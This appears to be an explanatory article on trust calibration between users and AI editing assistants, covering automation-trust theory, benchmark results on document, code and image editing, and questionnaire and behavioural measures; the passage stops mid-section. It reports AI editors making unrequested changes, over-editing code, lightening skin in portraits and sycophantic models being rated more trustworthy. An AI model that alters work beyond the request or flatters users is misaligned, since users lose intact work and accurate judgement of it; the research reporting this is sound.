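# Trust calibration between users and AI editing assistants

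## What does it mean to trust an editing assistant the right amount?

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an automated system matches how well the system works. The idea developed in research on factory control rooms and aircraft cockpits from the 1980s onwards, and researchers have since applied it to AI. AI editing assistants are programs that change existing text, images, designs, documents or code at a user's request. For each edit, the user has to decide how carefully to check the result and whether to keep it. The right decision depends on how often such edits go wrong.

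A tenant asks a writing assistant to halve a letter to the landlord. The new letter reads well, but "I will pay once the boiler works" has become "I will pay". A photographer asks an image editor to remove a passer-by from a wedding picture. The program fills the gap with plausible wall but also redraws the bride's hand, which overlapped the passer-by's coat. A programmer asks a coding assistant to make one function accept European dates, and the assistant rewrites a helper function that other files depend on. Each edit does what the user asked but also makes an unrequested change. This risk sets editing apart from asking a chatbot a question, because the user already has something worth keeping.

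Users can tell whether the assistant was right much more easily in some cases than in others. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students working with generative AI, reports that they tested code by running it but judged conceptual text by whether it "sounded right" against what they already knew, a test the tenant's letter would pass.

### Trust, reliability and reliance

An assistant's reliability is the share of its edits of a given kind that do what the user asked and leave the rest intact. Trust is the user's expectation that the assistant will do the task well, when the user stands to lose something if it does not. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a literature review for the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, also distinguishes a system's reliability from the user's trust in it. Reliance is what the user does, such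 as opening the assistant at all, accepting its edit or skipping the check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) likewise treats the choice to accept an output as a reliance decision.

People often confuse trust with reliance. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that later research still draws on, distinguishes them using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can affect whether one leads to the other. For example, a programmer may believe that the assistant has handled dates well before, feel fairly confident in it, and intend to read its rewrite properly, but then accept it unread because a meeting starts in two minutes. Besides time pressure, Lee and See list workload, perceived risk, the effort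 of engaging the system, and self-confidence, which is the user's belief that they could do the task without it. A fluent writer and a struggling one may expect the same from an assistant but use it very differently, because the fluent writer can do more without it.

So any of the three can change without the others. When a company replaces the model behind its writing assistant, reliability can change before any user notices. Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of an edit. Lee and See cite an experiment in which a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy and an informal one made it seem less so. According to the review *When AI performs, what remains* (2026), people also rated sycophantic language models as more trustworthy and preferred them.

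People can rely more on a source they trust less. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted human teaching assistants more than AI but turned to the AI more, because it was quick, private and available at any hour, and nobody would judge them for asking. One of them said, "I use it way more than I probably should." Eight interviews can't establish how common this is, and the students were comparing explanations of electrical circuits, not editing. But their reasons would apply equally to a writer with a draft due in the morning.

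Not everyone accepts that a person can trust a program. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 papers, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) point out that, strictly speaking, we rely on objects and trust only those to whom we ascribe intentions, which is why broken trust feels like betrayal and an object's failure doesn't. They add that users often treat automated systems as if they had intentions. The distinction matters little for calibration, because a user can expect too much or too little of an assistant whether or not they feel betrayed when it fails.

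### Where the idea comes from

Early research on trust in automation tried to explain accidents. Lee and See open with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew trusted a malfunctioning navigation system too much and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They contrast this with operators at some paper mills, who trusted automated controllers too little and lost much of the benefit by rejecting them. An engineer who knew only one of these cases would draw the wrong lesson from it.

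Kelly and colleagues say that experiments on the question began with Muir's doctoral work in Neville Moray's group in Toronto, published in 1987 and 1994. Muir took a model of trust in close relationships, built from predictability, dependability and faith, and applied it to operators supervising simulated industrial plant. When the operators said they trusted a machine, they mostly meant that they expected it to do its job competently. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of highly automated driving, also credits Muir with the standard researchers now use to judge trust, which is that it should correspond exactly to what the system can do. According to *How Much Trust is Enough* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026), Muir also recommended helping people see how trustworthy the machine is, helping them divide the work with it, and repairing whichever part of their trust is miscalibrated.

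In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and doesn't imply malice. Disuse is using it too little, which they found false alarms commonly cause. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without regard for the people who have to work with it. A firm that switches on automatic rewriting for all its staff because the licence includes it would be a modern example of abuse.

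Lee and See then connected the behaviour to trust, the attitude behind it. They define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Over-trust is more trust than those capabilities warrant, and it can lead to misuse; too little trust can lead to disuse. They called too little trust "distrust", which *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) replaces with "undertrust". The newer word is better, because a user who distrusts a bad assistant has made no mistake.

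They added two ideas, resolution and specificity, that matter more for editing than for pumps and boilers. Resolution is how much trust changes when reliability changes. It is poor if the assistant's reliability ranges from dreadful to excellent across different jobs and the user's trust barely moves. Functional specificity is high when a user trusts or doubts particular functions of the assistant, rather than only the assistant as a whole. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows the assistant's capability from moment to moment, for example as a long document starts to exceed what it can handle, rather than reflecting only how it has done over the months.

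Lee and See reduce the many proposed bases of trust to performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the assistant has done and how well. Process is how it works. Someone who knows that a program compares each word with a dictionary has one reason to trust its corrections, while someone who knows that a language model regenerates a whole paragraph to fix one word has a reason to reread the paragraph. Purpose is what the designers built the assistant to do and whether the current task fits that purpose, which it may not when a user asks a grammar tool to rebuild a table.

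Muir expected trust to start from observed behaviour and develop into faith. A later experiment by Muir and Moray found that trust started with faith, and attempts to repeat that experiment found that it started with dependability. Lee and See argue that there is no fixed order. People build trust from whatever information they have, and a new user of an editing assistant has a product description but no record of its work. People also infer one basis for trust from another. After a long run of correct spelling fixes, a user may conclude that the assistant's mechanism is sound, and then guess that it handles tables well too, without ever having tried it on one.

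These definitions and findings come from research on automation, and the definitions apply to editing better than the findings about behaviour do. In Lee and See's discussion, an operator can observe an automatic pump controller at work only by letting it control the pump. The user of an editing assistant can request an edit, read it and discard it, so they can check the assistant's work before relying on it, though they may not do so.

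### Spelling fixes and tables

Suppose an assistant gets 95% of spelling fixes and 60% of table restructurings right, and a user expects 85% of both to be right. That user under-trusts the assistant by 10 percentage points on spelling and over-trusts it by 25 on tables. These figures are invented, but measured failure rates do vary widely with the kind of edit.

Totals can hide the fact that a user trusts an assistant too little on one task and too much on another. For example, a user who expects the assistant to get 85% of every kind of request right might ask for 500 spelling fixes and 200 restructured tables. The assistant gets 475 of the fixes and 120 of the tables right, which is 595 out of 700, or 85%. The user expected 105 failures and got 105, but expected 75 in the spelling and 30 in the tables, while the real split is 25 and 80. If the user had made equal numbers of both requests,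 the average reliability would be 77.5%, and the user would look only mildly over-trusting.

Lee and See's terms describe more than one way to misjudge how much to trust an editing assistant. The table compares four users of the same assistant.

| Expects on spelling (true figure 95%) | Expects on tables (true figure 60%) | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | One expectation for everything, so neither functional specificity nor resolution |
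| 80% | 75% | Tells the two jobs apart, but a 35-point drop in reliability moves trust by only 5 points: poor resolution |
| 75% | 40% | Resolution is perfect, calibration is not: 20 points too low on both |
| 95% | 60% | Nothing |

An accurate expectation of 60% gives the user in the last row a reason to check the tables, but it doesn't show which ones are broken. Finding those takes a different skill, discrimination, which is the ability to tell good individual edits from bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly distinguishes trust, a broad impression of a system, from reliance, which users decide case by case.

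Treating trust as a percentage is a simplification. Lee and See call trust an attitude, and it involves feelings as well as estimates. The percentage represents the part that can be compared with the assistant's reliability.

### What the two mistakes cost

Users who trust an editing assistant too much send out damaged work without noticing, while those who trust it too little do by hand what it would have done well or check edits that didn't need checking. How much these mistakes matter depends on how much time and effort it takes to find out whether an edit is right, and how much harm a bad edit would do if missed.

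Let *t* be the user's trust and *r* the assistant's reliability, both expressed as the probability that an edit is right. Let *c* be the effort of checking one edit, and *L* the extra harm, in the same units, of an error found late rather than at once. This generously assumes that a check always finds the error. A user who weighs these things will check when (1 − *t*) × *L* is greater than *c*, but ought to check when (1 − *r*) × *L* is greater than *c*. Nobody calculates this for a minor edit, but it shows that misplaced trust does harm when it changes whether the user checks.

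Suppose checking a table takes 5 minutes and discovering a failure late wastes 20. The user thinks 15% of tables fail, so they expect to lose an average of 3 minutes per unchecked table, and checking seems wasteful. But 40% actually fail, so the average loss is 8 minutes. That is 3 minutes more than a check takes, or ten hours over the 200 tables. For spelling, suppose a check takes 6 seconds and a missed error wastes a minute. The user expects to lose an average of 9 seconds per unchecked fix, so they check every one. The actual average is 3 seconds, so checking wastes 3 seconds per fix, or 25 minutes over 500 fixes.

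The lopsided result comes from the numbers chosen, and under-trust can be the worse mistake. If the user gives up on the assistant and corrects 500 misspellings by hand, the lost time adds up. Lee and See also note that people who do not use a system get little information about it, so their trust has little chance to recover.

Over-trust may also weaken editors' skills over time. *When AI performs, what remains* reports a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI said they thought less critically, while those with more confidence in themselves said they thought more critically. The review also cites an observational study of endoscopists who had begun to use AI routinely. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The survey shows only a correlation between self-reports, the observational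 study cannot show that AI caused the drop, and colonoscopy is very different from copy-editing. Still, an editor who stops reading closely may well become worse at spotting errors the assistant introduces, which would make any over-trust more harmful.

The example also shows why researchers aim for accurate trust rather than more trust. If reassurance raises the user's trust in every task by 10 points, trust becomes accurate for spelling but is 35 points too high for tables. If a warning lowers it by 25 points instead, trust becomes accurate for tables but is 35 points too low for spelling. No uniform change can fix both. Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI that explains its outputs, where much of the research had examined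 whether explanations raise trust at all.

Beltrão and colleagues also argue for appropriate trust, but they suggest that a person's general propensity to trust a technology should be moderate to high, and that the answer "I trust it completely" may signal over-trust. This is a reasonable prompt to look closer, but it can't be the right standard for every system, because the range is set without regard to how reliable each system is. For example, an assistant that gets 60% of tables right does not deserve moderate-to-high trust with tables.

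### When poor calibration hardly matters

One could object that if an edit takes little effort and the user can undo it, it doesn't matter whether the expectation was off by 25 points. Wischnewski and colleagues observe that trust is not needed when the outcome is certain or irrelevant, since nothing is at risk.

The objection is partly right, because a wrong expectation does harm only when it changes what the user does. If checking a table takes five minutes, a user who expects 85% of tables to be right when only 60% are will make the wrong choice only if finding an error late would add between 12.5 and about 33 minutes of work. If it would add less, skipping the check is right anyway, and if it would add more, even this user will check. That range is fairly narrow, which suggests that moderate miscalibration is often harmless. But the range widens quickly as over-trust gets worse. For a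 user who expects 99% of tables to be right, it runs from 12.5 minutes to more than eight hours.

A missed error also doesn't prove that the user trusted the assistant too much. Kelly and colleagues report Moray's re-analysis of a well-known experiment in which operators had failed to notice faults in a reliable system. Moray concluded that the operators had most probably monitored the system about as often as was sensible, and that even an ideal schedule of checks lets some faults through. Similarly, the user who stops checking spelling fixes will miss 25 mistakes in 500 fixes, but is still right to stop checking, given the figures above.

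An undo button helps only a user who knows there is something to undo, though. The photographer may spot the bride's odd hand at a glance, but the missing condition in the tenant's letter is a silent error, meaning that nothing in the output or the interface draws attention to it. Once the letter is sent, the edit can no longer be reversed.

Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that trust can be compared with reliability only when there is a known right answer, a stable benchmark and a settled view of what the decision is about. Well-defined problems meet these conditions, but many real ones don't, and in those the AI may even change what the user wants and therefore how the user judges it. Their argument is conceptual, untested by experiment and about decision support, but editing requests include both kinds of problem.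 Some, such as "Correct the spelling", have a right answer. But people could disagree about the best response to "Make this letter warmer", and the user may come to prefer the assistant's idea of warmth after rereading the letter. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of such edits succeed.

But reliability also means leaving the rest of the text intact, and the objection doesn't apply to that. Although no fact settles whether the letter is now warm enough, the tenant can check whether it still makes the rent depend on the boiler.

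## How reliable are AI editing assistants, and where do they fail?

An editing assistant can make the requested edit wrongly or not at all, or it can change something else. In the tenant's letter, the assistant made only the second kind of mistake, because it shortened the letter as asked but dropped the boiler. If it had kept the boiler but left the letter at full length, it would have made only the first kind. Users tend to look where they asked for a change, so they find the first kind more easily than the second, which can be anywhere in the text.

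Researchers who test image editors often score how well an editor follows the instruction separately from how well it leaves everything else as it was. *GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, March 2026), a set of 1,200 test edits, calls the second "visual consistency". In the paper's example, an editor asked to turn a cotton shirt into a silk one has to get the sheen of the silk right without changing the wearer's face or the light in the background.

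An AI image editor can be good at following instructions but poor at keeping the rest of the image consistent, or the reverse. *EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports scores on EdiVal, a test that puts each image through three rounds of editing. In the first round, GPT-Image-1.5 and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 scored 75.2 and 75.4 out of 100 for following instructions, but 94.5 and 76.6 for consistency. By the third round, both had fallen to about 40 for following instructions, while their consistency scores were 88.5 and 58.0. Users who judged these editors only by whether the requested change appeared would trust them about equally.

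### Twenty edits to one document

To test an edit, researchers usually need somebody to write a correct version for comparison. In April 2026, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville) introduced DELEGATE-52, a test that avoids this by using edits that a second instruction can undo. In one example, the model is told to split a non-profit organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then to merge them back into one file in date order. A faultless model would return the original accounts, so any difference is damage.

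The model carries out each instruction in a new session, so it can't recall the original document. Each later pair of edits starts from the version the previous pair produced, and ten pairs make twenty interactions. The reconstruction score is sim(*s*, *ŝ*), where *s* is the original document, *ŝ* is the version returned after *k* interactions, and sim measures similarity from 0 to 1.

Laban and colleagues wrote a similarity measure for each of 52 kinds of document, including recipes, subtitles, music notation, crystallography files and Python code. For recipes, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it at all. General-purpose measures, including a language model acting as judge, accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in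 these scores.

The study ran 19 models on 310 sets of documents and tasks. Most documents were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. A token is a fragment of text, and a thousand tokens make roughly 750 English words. Each document came with other files on the same subject that the task didn't require. The table gives the reconstruction scores of six of the models as percentages. A critical failure is a pair of edits that lowers the document's score by at least 10 points.

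| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best final score, 80.9%, and the average model lost half the document. Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98% after twenty interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 domains. Python was the only domain where most models met it (17 of 19).

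A short trial would have misled a user choosing between GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5. After two interactions, GPT 5 led by less than half a point, but after twenty, Kimi led by almost 16 points. Extrapolating from the first two interactions wouldn't have helped. If every later pair of edits had done the same proportional damage as the first, GPT 5 would have finished at 41% and Kimi at 39%. Those estimates are 7 points too low for GPT 5 and 25 points too low for Kimi, so a user who relied on them would have trusted the better model too little.

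Few documents decline as steadily as the averages suggest. Models typically got through some pairs of edits almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair. These critical failures accounted for about 80% of all the damage. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had one in the first pair of edits and 38.1% had one by the end. A few clean edits are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be clean.

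Weaker models damaged documents mostly by deleting content, while the strongest models did so mostly by introducing errors into content they kept. Those errors are probably harder to spot, since a reader may notice that a recipe is missing a step but has no reason to question a wrong but plausible quantity of butter.

These percentages measure reliability only indirectly. A score of 80.9% means that about four-fifths of the document survived, on average, not that four in five edits were right. A botched merge and a stray change to a number both lower the score, so it doesn't separate the two kinds of failure. A model that ignored every instruction would get full marks, although Laban and colleagues checked that the models did attempt the edits.

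The simulation is harsher than ordinary use in some respects. The edits are large, and no user looks at the document between them. The simulation also includes irrelevant files, and removing them raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. In the main test, the models had to write out whole files, whereas many commercial assistants change only the relevant lines. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools to read and write files and run code, scores fell by a further 6 points on average. But they describe this tool setup as basic, so a well-designed editing product might still do better. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up from May, presents the study as a controlled evaluation and part of a wider effort to understand why models with strong benchmark scores fall short on certain real tasks.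 The scores are now eight months old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on later models.

### Code that works but has changed too much

The good results in Python need a qualification. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (September 2026), Zhu, Lim and Kan took 400 short Python functions that passed their tests and broke each one in one or two small places. Because they had put the bugs in themselves, they knew the smallest repair for each function. Half needed a change to a single token, and none needed changes to more than two lines. They asked models to fix the functions and measured how much more each model changed than necessary.

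The measure is *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*), where *C* is the broken function, *G* is the smallest repair and *M* is the model's repair. The distance *d* is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. A score of zero means the model changed no more than the smallest repair does.

One function needed a one-line fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and special handling for missing values. Both its version and the one-line fix passed all five tests.

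Models that were good at fixing bugs were not necessarily good at leaving the rest of the code alone. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, repaired 82.3% of the functions, but its average excess was 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Among the kinds of bug that provoked the most rewriting, code that took the wrong section of a list had both the highest repair rate, 87.4%, and the highest excess, 0.353. A programmer who judged the models by whether the tests passed would miss the over-editing.

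When Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 combinations of model and setting that they tried. The share of functions repaired also rose by 2.3 percentage points. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the excess.

Zhu and colleagues audited 100 of the most heavily rewritten repairs and judged the extra changes unnecessary in 82.3% of the cases they could decide. The rest were valid alternative fixes. Even a harmless addition makes a repair slower to check, since the programmer now has 60 new lines to read instead of one.

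Models are dependable with Python in DELEGATE-52 but make careless edits when asked to fix bugs, probably because the requests differ. DELEGATE-52 gives the model working code to rearrange. A request to fix something implies that the code is wrong, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that models then treat more of it as suspect than they should. The functions in their study averaged only about ten lines and the bugs were artificial, so the size of the effect in a large, real program is unknown.

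### Word documents and spreadsheets

*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents, which are language models that can open files and run programs by themselves, in November 2026. The test has 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word, 546 with a single command and 96 that combine several. A program opens each finished document in Word and checks both the requested change and certain things that should have stayed the same. An agent asked for a numbered list fails if it types "1." and "2." in front of two paragraphs, because typed numbers won't update when someone adds an item.

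The best agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 87.1% of the tasks, while three people doing the same tasks averaged 82.8%. The other seven agents scored between 44.5% and 66.7%. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than the people on single commands (87.5% against 85.2%) and much higher on combined tasks (84.4% against 69.4%). The best assistant now carries out explicit Word commands better than these three people did on average, and a user who assumes otherwise may trust it too little.

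The other agents failed in different ways, some much easier to notice. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 56.5% of the tasks and produced no document at all in 41.7%. In fewer than 2%, it handed over a document that was wrong or wouldn't open. Opus 5 passed far more tasks than Gemini, but it handed over a wrong document in 59 tasks, or 9%, so it made more of the errors that a user could miss. Gemini may have made fewer of these errors because it stopped on the tasks it would have got wrong. A single pass rate counts a missing document and a silent error equally, although a missing document is much easier to notice.

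In most of the 59 documents that Opus 5 got wrong, it edited the right object but gave it the wrong setting or structure, such as the wrong type of shadow. Only five involved a change to the wrong thing or an unrequested change, but each check covered only selected parts of the document and could have missed other errors of this kind.

*WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether agents could restore formatting that had been stripped from one object in a real Word document from the web. Each of the 280 tasks came in three versions: one listed all the changes, one told the agent to match another object, and one left the agent to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document. To pass, the agent had to get every changed attribute right.

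| | Instruction lists every change | Instruction points to an example | Agent must infer the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 77.1% | 40.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 55.4% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| People | 50.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

People usually made each change correctly but scored low because they overlooked one or two, and a single omission fails the task. The best way to phrase a request varied by assistant. Opus 4.6 did better with an example to copy than with a full list, while GPT-5.5 did better with the list.

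Ding and colleagues scored unrequested changes separately. When Opus 4.6 had to infer the formatting, they found that it had altered text or formatting unrelated to the request in 10.4% of the documents.

Tables had the highest average pass rate of the 15 areas in WordEval, at 83.2% across the eight agents, and pictures had the lowest, at 44.9%. In WordInferBench, tables ranked last. The WordEval table tasks include merging cells and evening out row heights, each of which takes a single command. Restoring a table's formatting, as WordInferBench requires, means getting the borders, shading and text right in many cells at once. A user who has seen an assistant do well at tasks like merging cells may therefore have no basis for trusting it with other table work.

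AI editing assistants are less reliable on longer jobs. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) tested them on 210 tasks in Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files, with four levels of difficulty ranging from a single edit to a job that draws on several documents. The best combination of model and software, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex with added guidance on handling documents, passed 67.1% of the tasks. Averaged over the different software it ran in, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of the single edits and 23.7% of the jobs with several documents.

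Excel had the highest pass rate of the four formats on single edits and the lowest on long jobs within one document. Averaged over all the models, including some weak ones, the pass rate on those long jobs was 5.8% for Excel and 23.3% for PDF. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the parts of a file depend on each other. Pages of a PDF are mostly independent, while a spreadsheet formula may draw on cells all over the workbook, so one mistake spreads. In a typical failure, the model typed a plausible number into a cell that needed a formula. The sheet looks finished, but the number doesn't update when someone changes the figures it should depend on.

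Newer models can do well on spreadsheets, at least in shorter tasks. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol completed 87.9% of its SpreadsheetBench tasks, which are based on questions from online forums, while GPT-5.4 mini completed 60.0%. But DocOps is a different test, so these scores don't show whether long Excel jobs are still as hard as they were in July.

None of these tests estimates how often an office worker's own requests succeed. DocOps and WordEval both use documents that their researchers made for the tests. WordEval is also as likely to include a rare command as a common one, and it leaves out spelling and grammar checking.

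### Photographs and faces

Xu and colleagues had five professional retouchers decide together which AI-edited photographs were usable. The retouchers reviewed results for 600 requests, 20 for each of 30 types of edit. FLUX.2-klein-9B, a general-purpose editor, produced nothing they considered usable for 42.7% of the requests.

Its success depended heavily on the type of edit. The retouchers accepted one or more of its results in at least 73.8% of style and effects cases. It failed in at least 72.5% of enhancement cases and at least 66.7% of geometry cases, such as rotation. In all of those failures, a specialised tool produced something usable.

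Even when an AI judge picked the best of several attempts by the general editor, the retouchers found the chosen image usable for only 45.2% of requests. When the judge could also choose from the specialised tools' results, that rose to 68.2%. FLUX.2-klein-9B is a fairly small model that anyone can download, and the leading commercial editors may well do better.

The differences between types of edit matter because people request some types more often than others. For *REALEDIT*, Sushko, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) collected photo-editing requests posted on Reddit between 2012 and 2021. Removals and enhancements were more common in these requests than in the standard test sets of the time, while additions were less common. A user who mainly wants old photographs improved could get far worse results than the average.

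Repeated edits damage images faster than text. In a small experiment with six sets of images, Laban and colleagues tested their paired edits on nine image models. No model scored above 65% after two interactions, and the best score after twenty was 30.4%.

People were the main subject of about 55% of the photographs in a sample of the Reddit requests. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined unrequested changes to faces, using 84 portraits balanced by race, gender and age. Three open-weight editors each received 20 requests per portrait, producing 5,040 edited images in total. The requests asked the editor to show the person as, for example, a chief executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. None asked for a change of race, gender or skin colour.

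According to two AI judges, the image editors lightened the person's skin in 62% to 71% of the images, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. The judges also saw a change in apparent race in 14% of the images of Indian people and 1% of those of White people. In some images, the requested change was faint or absent. For example, an editor asked to show a person as a wheelchair user returned a portrait with no visible change.

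The percentages for skin lightening are probably too high. Human raters scored 500 of the images on the same five-point scale, where 3 means no change in skin tone. Their averages for the three editors ranged from 3.18 to 3.22, compared with 3.46 to 3.64 from the AI judges for the same images, so the human raters saw only about a third as much lightening. They still saw significant differences between racial groups, so the evidence that the editors treat groups differently is stronger than the evidence for how often they lighten skin.

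Seo and colleagues chose requests that were likely to bring out stereotypes, so an edit such as removing a passer-by from a wedding picture might not have the same effect. Adding a description of the person's visible features to the request reduced the problem in FLUX.2-dev, the only editor they tried this on. The race-change score fell by 1.48 points on the five-point scale for Black people and by 0.06 for White people, whose score was already low.

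### Why these rates are hard to learn from use

The researchers could run hundreds of similar requests and knew what the right result looked like. A user has much less evidence. Suppose an assistant gets 90% of some kind of edit right and its failures are independent. After twenty such edits, about one user in eight will have seen no failures, and about as many will have seen four or more. The first group could reasonably conclude that the assistant is perfect, and the second that it fails at least a fifth of the time. This also assumes that users notice every failure, which they often don't, and it covers only one kind of edit, while WordEval alone has 231 commands.

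Users can see some of the warning signs in the request. Laban and colleagues found that GPT 5.2 had more trouble with edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting, merging or sorting into categories, than with local changes to the wording. Users can also see how long the document is, but the effect of length grows over repeated interactions. GPT 5.4's score fell from 97.3% after two interactions to 91.4% after twenty with documents of 1,000 tokens, and from 90.1% to 59.9% with documents of 10,000 tokens. Users who judge the assistant by its work on short memos, or by its first few edits to a long report, will expect too much of it later in the report.

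The software around the model is harder to judge, and it could make two editing assistants that advertise the same model perform very differently. In DocOps, GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of the tasks when limited to a fixed set of document tools. It passed 64.8% in Codex, where it could write and run its own programs, even without the added guidance.

Reliability also changes between model versions. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o finished DELEGATE-52 with a score of 14.7%, while GPT 5.4, from March 2026, finished with 71.5%. A user who gave up on AI editing after trying the older model would now be far too sceptical. But Zhu and colleagues found that the latest models were not consistently more restrained than the ones they replaced.

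A safeguard that helps one model can hurt another. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* reports on Jev, a separate component that checked each spreadsheet and could send it back for more work. With Jev, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate rose from 60.0% to 66.4%, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 87.9% to 81.1%. In one of GPT-6.1 Sol's tasks, Jev rejected a sheet because of blank cells that were supposed to be blank.

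## How do researchers measure whether trust matches reliability?

To measure calibration, a researcher needs comparable measures of what the user expects of the assistant and how often the assistant is right. Tests such as DELEGATE-52 and WordEval measure only the assistant's reliability. Most methods for measuring users' expectations come from studies of automation and AI advice, where a person supervises a machine or decides whether to take its recommendation. These methods work best for edits that are clearly right or wrong, such as spelling fixes, and need changes for open-ended edits.

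### Questionnaires

Researchers can measure trust by asking people about it. The best-known questionnaire for automated systems asks people to rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five of the statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is dependable", "I can trust the system" and "I am familiar with the system". Researchers usually cite the journal article that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, but *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) had already described the scale and the experiments behind it.

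Jian and colleagues built their trust questionnaire from people's ratings of words, whereas earlier questionnaires had followed theories of trust. Seven graduate students in linguistics and English helped them collect 96 words connected with trust, and 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. The two sets of ratings had correlations of about −0.95, so the researchers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Another 30 people then compared 30 of the words in 435 pairs and judged how similar each pair was. The researchers used cluster analysis to group the words and turned each group into a questionnaire statement. For example, "assurance" and "confidence" became "I am confident in the system".

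Only ten of those thirty people judged the words with automated systems in mind. Nobody in the experiments rated a system they had used, and nobody filled in the finished questionnaire. Jian and colleagues called it a proposed scale and said it could be validated by making a system worse and checking whether people both rely on the system less and rate it lower. Researchers still adopted the scale widely. Wischnewski and colleagues found it in 16 of the 96 studies they surveyed.

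A score on this scale can't show whether trust is calibrated. Suppose two people both average 5.5 out of 7, but one uses an assistant that gets 95% of edits right and the other uses one that gets 60% right. At most one of them is calibrated, and the scores don't show which. Knowing each assistant's reliability doesn't solve the problem, because no answer to "The system is dependable" means "I expect 80% of edits to be right". Researchers sometimes rescale a questionnaire to run from 0 to 1, but this doesn't turn the score into a probability. Someone who answers 4 out of 5 throughout gets a rescaled score of 0.75 without predicting that 75% of the results will be correct.

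The 12 statements also cover more than expected performance. As a user gets to know a bad assistant, their rating for "I am familiar with the system" might rise from 2 to 6. That alone raises the average by a third of a point, even though the user may have learned mainly what the assistant gets wrong. A single score for "the system" hides the difference between trust in its spelling fixes and trust in its tables, unless the researcher asks about each separately. Wischnewski and colleagues similarly complain that many trust scales distinguish performance, process and purpose, but few researchers use the distinction in their analysis.

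People's reports of how much they rely on an AI predict their behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Self-reported reliance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

### What users do

Many researchers therefore record behaviour, either alone or alongside a questionnaire. They may record how much of a task people hand over to the machine, or how often people end up with the machine's answer. The second measure is called agreement:

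agreement = final answers that match the machine's ÷ all final answers

Agreement with an AI assistant overstates reliance on it when people would have given the same answer anyway. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that agreement can't distinguish these cases from reliance. For example, a copy-editor who would have corrected the same typos agrees with the assistant on all of them without relying on it.

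To get round this, researchers ask people to answer before they see the machine's answer, and then let them revise. One can then count how often they switch:

switch fraction = changes to the machine's answer ÷ cases where the person first disagreed with it

Some studies divide by all decisions instead, which mixes in the cases where there was nothing to switch. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

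weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (machine's answer − first answer)

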